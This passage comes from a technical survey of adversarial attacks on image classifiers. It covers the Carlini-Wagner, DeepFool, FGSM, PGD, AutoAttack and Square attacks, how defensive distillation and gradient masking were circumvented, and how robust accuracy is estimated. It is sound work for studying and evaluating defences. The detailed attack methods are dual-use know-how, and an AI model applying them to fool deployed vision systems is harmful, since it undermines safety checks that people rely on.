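| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 | 1.8 |
| Autoencoder features, 400 units | 1.9% | 0.086 | 2.4 |

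Weight decay is a training penalty on large weights. The strongest penalty more than doubled the distortion the attack needed, but that model misclassified a fifth of ordinary test images. The two networks with hidden layers were far more accurate than the linear models and about as easy to fool as the least robust of them.

Random noise lowered accuracy much less. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times the size of a typical adversarial perturbation here, made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%.

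Szegedy and colleagues also fed the images made for one network to the others. The table gives the error rates for four of the six networks, with their errors on unaltered training images in the first row.

| Images made for | Distortion | Linear, weak decay | Linear, strong decay | 100-unit network | 200-unit network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (unaltered) | 0 | 6.7% | 21.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Linear, weak decay | 0.062 | 100% | 22.7% | 2% | 3.9% |
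| Linear, strong decay | 0.14 | 71.9% | 100% | 48.1% | 47% |
| 100-unit network | 0.058 | 28.9% | 21.1% | 100% | 6.6% |
| 200-unit network | 0.065 | 38.2% | 23.8% | 20.3% | 100% |
| (Gaussian noise) | 0.1 | 5.0% | 18.3% | 0% | 0% |

Some of these adversarial examples transfer. Images made for the 200-unit network fooled the 100-unit network 20.3% of the time, while larger random changes never did. But the strongly penalised linear model's error rates of 21% to 24% show almost no transfer, because it misclassifies 21.2% of unaltered images. The images that transferred best also had by far the largest distortion.

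Training on different data weakened the effect further. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training set into halves and trained a network with the same architecture on each half. Adversarial images made for the first network fooled the second only 5.9% of the time, against 2.4% for noise of about the same size. When they enlarged the perturbations to a distortion of 0.1, the rate rose to 43%. One would expect this of a minimum-distance attack, because it stops just past one network's boundary, and another network's boundary is probably in a slightly different place.

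### DeepFool and the saliency-map attack

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) dropped the penalty and the search over c. Its attack replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current image, uses the exact distance formula to find the nearest boundary with another label, and moves the image to that boundary. It repeats this until the label changes, then lengthens the total perturbation by 2% to make sure the image crosses the boundary. On a small CIFAR-10 network, the average perturbation was 3.0% of the image's l_2 norm, compared with 3.9% for the L-BFGS attack, and the attack took 0.22 seconds instead of more than 7. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that this greedy procedure may not find the shortest perturbation.

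Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, aimed instead to change few pixels, which means a small l_0 count. Their attack computes how each pixel affects each of the network's outputs and combines these effects into a saliency map. In the form given in *Adversarial Examples*, a pixel scores zero if raising it would lower the target label's output or raise the total of the others. Otherwise its score is the product of the sizes of the two effects. The attack changes the highest-scoring pixels, recomputes the map and repeats until it reaches the target label or runs out of budget. On MNIST it succeeded 97.10% of the time and changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784.

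### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner returned to the penalty method in 2016 and changed nearly every part of it. For a target label t, their l_2 attack solves

$$\min_{\delta} \; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot M(x+\delta), \qquad M(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

where Zᵢ is the logit for label i. With κ = 0, M is the target's shortfall behind the highest other logit, and it is zero once the target has caught up. From then on the attack has nothing to gain from more confidence and only tries to shorten δ. Cross-entropy, by contrast, keeps falling as confidence rises, so it keeps pulling the image further past the boundary.

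In the linear example, with the logit difference as the score, the attack minimises t² + c·max(1 − 5t, 0) along the shortest route, where t is now the length of δ. The minimum is at a length of exactly 0.2 for every c of 0.08 or more. In the cross-entropy version, the length approached 0.2 only as c approached 2.5.

The constant now multiplies the loss, so the search goes the other way, towards the smallest c that works. In theory, a larger c would do no harm in the linear example. In practice, the first steps of gradient descent with a large c move quickly towards the target label and do little to keep the distance small. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and with c above 1 it always succeeded but found more distant examples. The smallest successful c gave a result within 5% of the best one in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

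Carlini and Wagner chose this loss after comparing seven. With random target labels on MNIST, the margin loss and cross-entropy both always succeeded, with average distortions of 3.47 and 4.35 respectively. Three losses computed directly from the softmax probabilities succeeded on only 44% to 55% of images. Near the original image, the target's probability is close to zero and almost flat, so the attack makes progress only if c is very large. The average c for one of these losses was about a million. Near the boundary, the probability rises steeply and the same c is far too large. The logits change almost linearly along the way, so a single c can work for the whole path.

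Carlini and Wagner also removed the box constraint. Instead of searching over δ, they search over a vector w with no limits on its values and set

$$x'_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(w_i) + 1\big)$$

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, every pixel value lies between 0 and 1 whatever w is. This let Carlini and Wagner use any optimiser, and they chose Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts its step sizes. Clipping the pixels after each step worked about as well with the margin loss, giving an average distortion of 3.41. The attack starts from several random points near the image and rounds the final pixels to whole steps of 1/255, because changes this small may be lost when the image is saved to a file.

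The other two norms need extra steps. An l_0 count has no useful gradient, so the l_0 attack runs the l_2 attack repeatedly. After each success, it finds the pixel whose change contributed least, restores it and bars it from changing again. It stops when the l_2 attack can no longer succeed with the remaining pixels. The saliency-map attack instead starts with no changed pixels and adds them. On MNIST, with random targets, the Carlini-Wagner l_0 attack changed 16 pixels on average, while two variants of the saliency-map attack changed 45 and 56.

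The gradient of the l_∞ norm depends only on the largest change. Gradient descent shrinks that change, another becomes the largest, and the search swings back and forth. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change above a threshold τ. They start with τ = 1, and each time the attack keeps all changes below τ, they lower it by 10%.

Carlini and Wagner report that on ImageNet they could obtain any desired label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel. On average, however, their attack needed an l_∞ change of 0.01, or about two and a half steps in an 8-bit image, to produce the least likely label. An untargeted error needed an average change of 0.004, or one step.

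### Defensive distillation

The main test of the attack was against defensive distillation, a defence from Papernot's group. The designer first trains a network whose softmax divides every logit by a "temperature" T, such as 100. A second network of the same shape then learns to reproduce the first one's probabilities, also at temperature T, but runs at temperature 1 when in use. In the original tests, raising T from 1 to 100 cut the success rate of attacks on MNIST from 91% to 0.5%.

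Carlini and Wagner reached the target label on every image in all three norms. The table gives the average size of the change for random targets.

| Norm | MNIST, standard | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_0 (pixels) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| l_2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| l_∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that defensive distillation adds almost no value. That is fair for MNIST, where they also found no correlation between distillation temperature and the distance to the adversarial example. On CIFAR-10, though, distillation increased the l_2 and l_∞ distances by about 80%. That is a real increase, but an l_2 distance of 0.60 is still a small change, and the network is far from the near-immunity suggested by the earlier 0.5% attack success rate.

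Most of the older attacks failed because of rounding. A network trained at T = 100 learns logits about 100 times larger than usual, and at temperature 1 nothing scales them back down. If one logit leads another by 5, the softmax ratio between them is e^−5, or about 0.007. If it leads by 500, the ratio is about 10^−217, which a 32-bit number stores as zero. The gradient also rounds to zero, so L-BFGS stops. Carlini and Wagner showed that dividing the logits by T before the softmax made L-BFGS work again. The variant of the saliency-map attack that uses the logits directly failed instead because it gives equal weight to changes in every logit, even when a label is so unlikely that the change makes no practical difference. Distillation magnifies these irrelevant changes, so the attack may find no pixel worth changing. The adversarial examples still existed, but certain algorithms could no longer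 find them, and the same was true of many later defences.

Carlini and Wagner also broke distillation by finding adversarial examples on an ordinary network and transferring them to the distilled one. Their attack continues until the target class's logit exceeds every other logit by κ, so raising κ produces examples well past the decision boundary. Between two ordinary MNIST networks trained on different halves of the data, nearly all examples transferred at κ = 20. From an ordinary network to a distilled one, nearly all transferred at κ = 40.

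### Current uses

Researchers now use minimum-distance attacks mainly to measure robustness at every budget at once. The attack returns one distance per image, and the share of images whose distance exceeds ε estimates robust accuracy at ε. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) plotted this estimate against ε for 30 defended networks in the l_0, l_1, l_2 and l_∞ norms and ranked the networks by the area under the curve. They found that rankings at a single budget were sensitive to the budget chosen. When they varied the l_2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 networks moved by at least five places. They used newer attacks, not L-BFGS or Carlini-Wagner.

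A good implementation of the Carlini-Wagner attack still performs well. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, allowing each implementation up to 2,000 passes through the network per image. It scored each one against the shortest perturbation that any of them had found, so 100% means matching the best result on every image. Against an undefended CIFAR-10 network in the l_2 norm, the best Carlini-Wagner implementation scored 96%, compared with 98.9% for the top-scoring attack and 67% for DeepFool. Another library's version of Carlini-Wagner scored only 65% on the same network.

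Every distance that these attacks report is only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, since a better search might find a closer one. Scionis and colleagues use this to save computing time. If a short search already makes a new defence look worse than an established one, they can stop, because more searching cannot make it look better. However, this compares the new defence only with the current estimate for the established one, which a better attack could also lower.

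The gap between the bound and the true smallest change can be very large. Cinà and colleagues tested a network whose defence makes its gradients misleading. One version of DeepFool found an error for every image but scored only 0.9%, because the errors were so far from the original images. The best attack scored 95.8%. Anyone relying on DeepFool alone would have thought the network extremely robust.

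Even strong attacks miss some adversarial examples. Scionis and colleagues tested a defended ImageNet network with AutoAttack, the set of four attacks used for the RobustBench leaderboard, and allowed perturbations with an l_2 norm of up to 3. AutoAttack failed to fool the network on 203 of 1,000 images. Their own combination of attacks failed on only 155, so at least 48 of the images on which AutoAttack failed did have an adversarial example within the limit. Those 155 images may have one too, and only a proof covering the whole l_2 ball around each image could rule that out.

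## Attacks that search a fixed ball: from fast gradient sign to projected gradient descent

A minimum-distance attack has to weigh the size of a change against the error it causes. Fixing ε removes that trade-off, because the adversary can use any point in the ball where the loss is high enough to cause an error. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the search that takes the least computation, a single step, and most later attacks on a fixed ball repeat or refine that step.

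### The fast gradient sign method

Write g for the input gradient at the starting point. For a small perturbation, the loss is close to a linear approximation:

$$J(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx J(\theta, x, y) + \sum_{i=1}^{d} g_i \delta_i$$

Under an l_∞ budget, the adversary can choose each δᵢ between −ε and ε without regard to the others. The term gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has the full size ε and the same sign as gᵢ. The best perturbation against the approximation is therefore

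$$\delta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

This is the fast gradient sign method. It raises the approximated loss by ε‖g‖₁, and Hölder's inequality shows that no allowed perturbation can raise it more. Only the sign of each gradient entry affects the step, so a value with a gradient of 0.001 moves as far as one with a gradient of 10. The adversary clips any value that the step takes outside the range from 0 to 1.

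The attack needs one forward and one backward pass through the network. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, a shallow softmax classifier (a linear model with one output per digit) misclassified 99.9% of the adversarial examples with an average confidence of 79.3%. A maxout network misclassified 89.4% of its adversarial examples with an average confidence of 97.6%. On preprocessed CIFAR-10 images with ε = 0.1, a convolutional network had an error rate of 87.15%. For logistic regression the step is exact, since no other perturbation in the ball moves the score further.

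Because the attack took so little computation, Goodfellow and colleagues could make fresh adversarial examples throughout training, which had been impractical with L-BFGS. They gave equal weight to the loss on ordinary images and the loss on perturbed ones. The maxout network's error rate on fast gradient sign examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size did almost nothing. The error rate was 86.2% when each pixel moved randomly up or down by ε, and 90.4% when the noise was uniform between −ε and ε. The network's improvement was measured here only against the attack it trained on, which turned out to be a serious weakness.

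Researchers still use the single-step attack as a quick check. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) treats it as a lower bound on attack strength. A model that fails against it is not robust, but passing does not mean the model will withstand an attack that searches the ball more thoroughly.

### Projected gradient descent

The gradient describes the loss only near the point where the adversary computes it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes shorter steps and computes a new gradient after each one. The l_∞ version works as follows:

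1. Start at a random point in the ball, and clip it so that it is a valid image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every value by α, the step size, in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project the result, which means moving it to the nearest valid image in the ball.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. Restart from another random point if there is time, and count the attack as successful if any run finds an error.

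Mądry and colleagues write steps 2 to 4 as one update, where Π is the projection:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

The name says "descent" although the attack climbs, because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.

*The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, by Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, describes an earlier attack, the basic iterative method, as the same loop without the random start. As few as three steps of this attack could cut an ImageNet model's accuracy to about 2%. The random start is meant to keep the search from always climbing to the same local maximum, a point where the loss is higher than anywhere nearby but perhaps not the highest in the ball.

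A small example shows what the extra steps buy. Take an image with two values, and let a and b be the changes to them. The model is correct as long as this score is positive:

$$s(a,b) = 0.11 + 0.5a + 0.1b + 2ab$$

The l_∞ budget is 0.2, so a and b can each be anything from −0.2 to 0.2. (We assume the original values are far enough from 0 and 1 that clipping doesn't matter.) The gradient of s is (0.5 + 2b, 0.1 + 2a), which is (0.5, 0.1) at the starting point. Both entries are positive, so the fast gradient sign method lowers both values by the full budget, to (−0.2, −0.2). The linear approximation predicts a score of 0.11 − 0.10 − 0.02 = −0.01, which would be a misclassification. But the term 2ab adds 0.08, so the true score is 0.07 and the attack fails.

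PGD with a step of 0.1, started from zero rather than at random to keep the arithmetic simple, goes like this:

| Point (a, b) | Score s | Gradient of s | Next point |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.11 | (0.5, 0.1) | (−0.1, −0.1) |
| (−0.1, −0.1) | 0.07 | (0.3, −0.1) | (−0.2, 0) |
| (−0.2, 0) | 0.01 | (0.5, −0.3) | (−0.3, 0.1), projected to (−0.2, 0.1) |
| (−0.2, 0.1) | −0.02 | | |

After the first step, the second entry of the gradient has changed sign, so the attack starts raising b instead of lowering it. The third step would take a to −0.3, but the projection moves it back to −0.2. The score is now negative, so the model misclassifies the input. One more step would reach (−0.2, 0.2), where the score is −0.05, the lowest in the ball.

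The first gradient entry is positive everywhere in the ball, so PGD always lowers a, and once a is below −0.05, it always raises b. With a step of 0.1, PGD therefore reaches the best corner of this surface from any starting point in at most seven steps, which is not guaranteed on a real network.

If the steps are too small, the attack can stop short of the edge of the ball. With α = 0.01, ten steps from zero cover only half the distance to the edge, ending at (−0.1, −0.01) with a score of 0.061, well short of an error. A random start can be up to 2ε from the best point in any one value, so the number of steps times α should be at least 2ε. The 40 steps of 0.01 that Mądry and colleagues used on MNIST add up to 0.4, which is too little to cross a ball 0.6 wide, but their 100-step attack could cross it.

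### Steps and projections in the other norms

The best step depends on which norm defines the budget. For l_2, the linear approximation rises fastest along the gradient, so the adversary keeps the relative sizes of the gradient's entries. For the example gradient (0.5, 0.1), the l_∞ direction is (1, 1) and the l_2 direction is (0.98, 0.20).

| Norm | Step of length α | Projection onto the ball |
|---|---|---|
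| l_∞ | α sign(g) | limit each change to between −ε and ε |
| l_2 | α g / ‖g‖₂ | if δ is too long, multiply it by ε / ‖δ‖₂ |
| l_1 | α on the single value with the largest gradient entry | shrink all changes by a common amount, stopping at zero |

After an l_2 projection, the adversary clips the image to the valid range. Because the original image is already valid, clipping never makes a change larger, so the result stays in the ball. The l_2 step is easy to get wrong. The formula printed in *SDM* scales the gradient to length 1 and then takes its sign, which discards the scaling and leaves an l_∞ step with an l_2 projection.

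*Mind the box* explains why the l_1 case is harder. The steepest step changes only one of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, so an attack with a hundred steps makes very slow progress. It helps somewhat to take the valid range into account. The best l_1 step then pushes the value with the largest gradient entry to its limit, then the next, until the total change reaches epsilon. On a random image, a value can move by 0.5 on average, so with an epsilon of 12 the step changes about 24 values, still less than 1% of the image.

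The projection is also harder to get right. Earlier l_1 attacks projected onto the ball and then clipped to the range [0, 1], which leaves budget unused. Suppose the starting point is (0.9, 0.5), the budget is 0.5 and a step leads to (1.5, 1.0). The changes are 0.6 and 0.5. Projecting onto the l_1 ball reduces each by 0.3, to 0.3 and 0.2. Clipping then cuts the first change to 0.1, because 0.9 can rise only to 1, so the total change is 0.3. The exact projection finds the nearest point that meets both limits, which has changes of 0.1 and 0.4 and uses the whole budget. It takes about as long to compute as the earlier method, and it improved nearly every attack in the comparison.

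*Mind the box* proposes an l_1 attack that starts by changing a fifth of all the values at once and changes fewer in later steps. A variant spends the first 60% of its steps in balls of three and then two times the permitted radius, where good points are easier to reach, and the rest in the permitted ball.

### 100,000 restarts and the first-order conjecture

PGD finds a local maximum, and a neural network's loss can have many of these inside one ball. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues investigated how much it matters which one the attack finds, using both ordinary networks and networks trained on adversarial examples. They took five images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, started PGD from 100,000 random points in the l_∞ ball around each image, and ran it until the loss stopped rising.

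The final losses for any one image were close together, with no extreme outliers, but the maxima were far apart. The distances between them were about what one would expect for random points in the ball, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees. On the straight line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. The loss landscape therefore had many separate peaks of nearly the same height.

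From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that an adversary who uses only gradients of the loss "will not find significantly better local maxima than PGD". Such attacks are called first-order, after the first derivative. If the conjecture were true, a network that withstood PGD would withstand every first-order attack. They compared this to cryptography, where a system counts as secure if no adversary can break it with a realistic amount of computing time.

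The experiment is good evidence about typical maxima but only weak evidence about rare ones. If one random start in a million leads to an isolated maximum, 100,000 restarts will miss it about nine times out of ten. A region can easily be that small in hundreds of dimensions. On MNIST, a box half as wide as the ball in every direction fills 2^−784 of the ball's volume. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that such maxima might exist and argued only that first-order methods would have trouble finding them.

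### Training against PGD

The conjecture mattered because their training method depended on it. In their min-max problem, the designer chooses parameters that keep the average worst-case loss small. If PGD comes close to finding the worst case, the designer can solve the problem approximately by training on its output. For each batch of images, the training program runs PGD against the current network, replaces the images with the perturbed ones, and updates the parameters to lower the loss on them.

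Changing a network's parameters also changes which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, shows that for a smooth loss one can still compute the gradient at the current worst perturbation as if that perturbation were fixed, and that stepping against this gradient lowers the worst-case loss. Neural networks do not strictly meet the theorem's conditions, because their usual components have kinks and PGD finds the maximum only approximately. In the experiments, though, the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

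At the large MNIST budget, a network trained on the single sign step overfitted to the narrow set of examples that the step produces and had no resistance to PGD. The worked example suggests how this can happen. The loss surface can curve so that the corner chosen by the first gradient is harmless while another corner still causes an error. At smaller budgets, the loss was often close enough to linear for the sign step to find roughly the same examples as PGD.

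Size mattered too. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, the networks ended up giving the same label to every image, although the same networks could learn ordinary classification. For CIFAR-10 they used a network ten times wider than the standard version. The results, as the share of test images labelled correctly, were:

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
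| none | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| fast gradient sign | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD as in training (40 steps; 7 steps) | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| longer PGD (100 steps; 20 steps) | 91.8% | 45.8% |
| PGD, 100 steps and 20 restarts | 89.3% | not reported |

The figures of 89% and 46% were records in 2017 but have since been surpassed. With ordinary training, the wide CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% on unaltered images, and adversarial training lowered that by about eight points. Adversarial training was also slow, because taking seven attack steps before every update requires about eight times as many passes through the network.

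The MNIST column seems slightly inconsistent with the restart study. If all the peaks are nearly the same height, restarts should hardly help, but 20 of them cut accuracy from 91.8% to 89.3%. On images near the boundary, a small difference in loss can change whether the answer is right.

### How the conjecture has fared

The conjecture has held up well for networks like the ones Mądry and colleagues trained, as years of work on better attacks found only a few more errors. The best-known retest is by Croce and Hein (2020), who built the combined attack AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They lowered the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%, and that of the MNIST network from 89.62% to 88.50%.

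It has not held up well for networks in general. On one CIFAR-10 defence in the same study, an improved PGD that maximised cross-entropy left accuracy at 89.48%, but the same search with another loss function reduced it to zero. In several such cases, the cause is the rounding problem that had protected defensive distillation. Croce and Hein examined another network on which PGD seemed to leave about 80% accuracy and found that almost every entry of its gradient was exactly zero. Dividing the logits by a constant, which changes none of the network's predictions, made PGD far more effective. AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 40.22%.

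Even with sound gradients, PGD can miss a misclassified point in the ball, because the point with the highest cross-entropy may be classified correctly. *SDM* measured how often this happens. On a ResNet-18 trained against PGD, PGD failed on 190 CIFAR-10 images where a Carlini-Wagner attack confined to the same ball succeeded. On those images, the cross-entropy of PGD's failed attempts was on average 0.105 higher than that of the successful Carlini-Wagner attempts. Across the settings tested, the problem affected 1.5% to 3% of images. These cases show that a network isn't necessarily robust when PGD finds no higher loss, though they don't contradict the conjecture as worded, which concerns the height of the maxima.

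No other single attack has replaced PGD as the strongest. Sheatsley and colleagues split well-known attacks into interchangeable parts: four loss functions, three ways of weighting the gradient, three norms, four optimisers, an optional random start and an optional change of variables from Carlini and Wagner. Combining these parts gave 576 attacks, 568 of them new. The best attack depended on the dataset, the norm, the computing budget and whether the network had been adversarially trained.

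### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein combined four attacks that fail in different circumstances. They count an image as broken if any one of the attacks succeeds.

| Part | Kind of search | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | PGD with automatic step size | 100 steps |
| APGD with the DLR loss | the same, aimed at specific wrong labels | 100 steps for each of 9 labels |
| FAB | minimum-distance attack | 100 steps for each of 9 labels |
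| Square Attack | random search without gradients | 5,000 queries |

Auto-PGD (APGD) removes the need to choose a step size. It starts with a step size of 2ε, enough to cross the ball, and adds some momentum, so that each move keeps part of the direction of the last. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the moves since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at the current step size. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. After each halving, APGD returns to the best point so far. The search therefore ranges over the whole ball at first, then narrows to the area around the best point found.

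The DLR loss (difference of logits ratio) deals with the rounding problem. If z is the vector of logits and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are its largest and third-largest entries, then

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

The numerator compares the correct label's logit with the highest wrong one, as the margin does, and the denominator cancels the scale. With logits of 5, 3 and 1 and the first label correct, the loss is −2/4 = −0.5. With logits of 500, 300 and 100 it is still −0.5, although the softmax probabilities of the wrong labels round to zero. AutoAttack uses a targeted version of this loss and tries as targets the nine wrong labels with the highest scores on the original image.

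Changing the loss lowered accuracy more than automating the step size did. Average accuracy over 43 networks was 54.84% under the best fixed-step version of PGD with cross-entropy, 54.00% under APGD with cross-entropy, and 48.53% under APGD with the untargeted DLR loss.

FAB (fast adaptive boundary attack) resembles DeepFool but also pulls the perturbed image back towards the original to keep the perturbation small. It succeeds if it finds an error within ε. It often finds errors on images that APGD misses. On one CIFAR-10 defence, the DLR attack reduced accuracy to 33.61% and FAB reduced it to 31.19%, while all four attacks together reduced it to 29.35%.

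AutoAttack needs no tuning because Croce and Hein fixed every setting once, for all datasets, networks and norms, and APGD adapts its only sensitive setting while it runs. With PGD, researchers testing their own defence must choose a step size, a loss and a number of restarts, and they have little reason to keep looking for the choices that make the defence look worst. With its fixed settings, AutoAttack measured lower accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of 49 deterministic defences, by more than ten points for 13 of them. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, it was still the standard tool in 2026.

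### Square Attack

The fourth part, *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), does not use gradients, so a defence cannot stop it by making gradients vanish or mislead. It is designed for a black-box adversary who sees the score for each label. It tries a random change and keeps it only if the margin between the correct label and the highest-scoring other label shrinks.

Purely random changes would take far too long, so the attack restricts its proposals in two ways. It considers only the corners of the ball, where every value has moved by the full ε, because successful l_∞ perturbations usually lie there. (In the two-value example there are four corners, and the model errs at exactly one of them.) And it changes values in square blocks, because the convolutional networks commonly used for images respond strongly to them. The l_∞ version has these steps:

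1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, moving each colour channel of each stripe up or down by ε at random.
2. Choose a random position for a square.
3. For each colour channel, set the change throughout the square to +ε or −ε at random, and clip the result to a valid image.
4. Keep the new image if the margin has shrunk.
5. Repeat from step 2, with smaller squares as time goes on, until the network errs or the queries run out.

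The squares begin at a chosen fraction of the image's area, and the attack halves that fraction eight times on a fixed schedule. If it begins at 10% of a CIFAR-10 image, the squares shrink from 10 by 10 pixels to a single pixel. Shrinking the squares serves the same purpose as shrinking the step size. The l_2 version is more complicated, because strengthening one part of the perturbation means weakening another. It picks two windows, removes the perturbation from one and uses the l_2 norm this frees to strengthen the perturbation in the other.

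Against most adversarially trained networks, Square Attack is the weakest of the four. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) uses this to check its own defence, because a white-box attack should beat a black-box one such as Square Attack unless the gradients are unreliable. One CIFAR-10 defence in Croce and Hein's study failed this check. Square Attack reduced its accuracy to 20.44%, while the DLR attack left it at 32.34% and FAB found no errors beyond those the network already made on unperturbed images.

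The check is less clear on MNIST. Square Attack, a random search with squares that uses no gradients, was the strongest attack or tied for strongest on all nine MNIST networks. On the best network from Mądry's group, it left 88.56% accuracy, compared with 90.57% for APGD with either loss. This does not contradict the conjecture, which is about first-order attacks, but Mądry and colleagues had expected adversaries without gradient access to be weaker.

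### Improvements since 2024

AutoAttack is slow, and most recent work tries to get the same result from a single attack. The usual method is to keep the PGD loop and change the loss. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) maximises the margin between softmax probabilities instead of the margin between logits, and its attack was fast enough to test ImageNet networks on a million images.

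*SDM*, from May 2026, also works with probabilities but splits the search into stages. It first lowers the probability of the correct label, then those of the other leading labels one by one, so that the probability they lose goes to the strongest wrong label. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 labels, its success rate was on average 0.25 points below AutoAttack's, with 15% to 20% of the computation. On one ImageNet network, SDM reached a success rate of 70.31% in 3.12 hours, while AutoAttack reached 70.52% in 111.92 hours.

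Against one CIFAR-10 defence, most of SDM's gain over plain PGD comes from dropping the cross-entropy loss, which researchers had known how to do for years. Plain PGD succeeded on 48.47% of images, PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss on 53.70%, and SDM on 54.43%. Under the l_2 norm, SDM's lead over PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss was much larger.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, kept the cross-entropy loss but reduced the rounding error in its gradient. Before each step, their attack rescales the logits so that the gap between the top two has a chosen size t. If t is large, the gradient rounds to zero, as it did with distillation. If t is close to zero, the scaling factor itself makes the gradient tiny. An intermediate value of t makes the useful part of the gradient as large as possible. This value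 is about 1.28 when there are only two labels. With more labels, the attack recalculates it from the logits at every step.

With 100 steps, this attack left 65.95% accuracy on a strong CIFAR-10 network, against 65.87% for AutoAttack, which by their count takes at least 4,900 steps. On the network where ordinary PGD had left 79.12%, this attack left 40.12%. But it sometimes fell further behind AutoAttack. On one CIFAR-10 network it left 47.05% and AutoAttack left 39.76%, and on MNIST it left up to 3.7 points more than AutoAttack. A single attack that nearly matches AutoAttack on most networks can still badly overestimate the robustness of another, and AutoAttack combines different attacks to guard against this.

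Other researchers save time by trimming AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB, which was ineffective against the networks tested, and cuts APGD from 100 steps to 40. The resulting accuracies are about half a percentage point higher than those on the RobustBench leaderboard. This difference is harmless when every network in a comparison is attacked the same way, but neighbouring entries on a leaderboard can be only half a point apart.

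Plain PGD remains in wide use, partly because it needs only a gradient from the model. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, ran it against LLaVA and Llama 3.2 Vision, two models that answer written questions about pictures. The attack made both models less accurate. Llama 3.2 Vision was less accurate than LLaVA on unaltered pictures but lost less accuracy under attack, especially with larger perturbation budgets.

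## What robust accuracy measures and how to test it

An attack gives an answer for one image at a time. To score a whole model, researchers estimate how many images have an error somewhere in their ball. According to Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, this is the standard measure in papers on defences, and sometimes the only one. For a classifier f, a budget ε and labelled images drawn at random, the robust error is

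$$R_\epsilon(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathbb{1}\big(\text{some } x' \in \mathcal{B}_\epsilon(x) \text{ has } f(x') \neq y\big)\Big]$$

The indicator 𝟙 is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so R is the expected share of images with an error in their ball. Robust accuracy is 1 − R. Images that the model gets wrong without any alteration also count as errors, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy (the accuracy on unaltered images).

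The formula takes the worst case inside each ball, then averages over images, so a robust accuracy of 60% guarantees nothing about any particular new image.

### Bounds from attacks and from proofs

Suppose a researcher tests a model on 100 images. An attack finds errors in the balls around 40 of them, including any images the model got wrong before any perturbation. A verifier, a program that looks for proofs, shows that the model is correct throughout the balls around another 35. The remaining 25 are undecided.

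| Images | Finding | Robust? |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | the attack found an error | no |
| 35 | the verifier proved that there is none | yes |
| 25 | neither | unknown |

Robust accuracy on these images is at most 60%, because 40 of them have known errors, and at least 35%, because 35 have been proven robust. A better attack can only lower the upper bound, and a better verifier can only raise the lower bound, which is called certified accuracy. Most papers report the upper bound as "robust accuracy". As Gilmer and colleagues point out, this is the wrong bound for anyone who needs to know the least that a model will achieve.

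Robust accuracy is also subject to sampling error. With 100 test images, the measured value can easily differ by ten percentage points from the robust accuracy over all images of that kind, and with 10,000 by about one point. Proofs do not remove this uncertainty. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a certificate usually covers only the specific images tested, whereas a proof about a cryptographic algorithm covers every input.

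### Why the exact figure is hard to compute

Most image networks are built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. As long as no unit switches between these states, the network is linear and finding the worst perturbation is easy. But n units have up to 2^n combinations of states, and the inputs in a single ball can produce a huge number of them.

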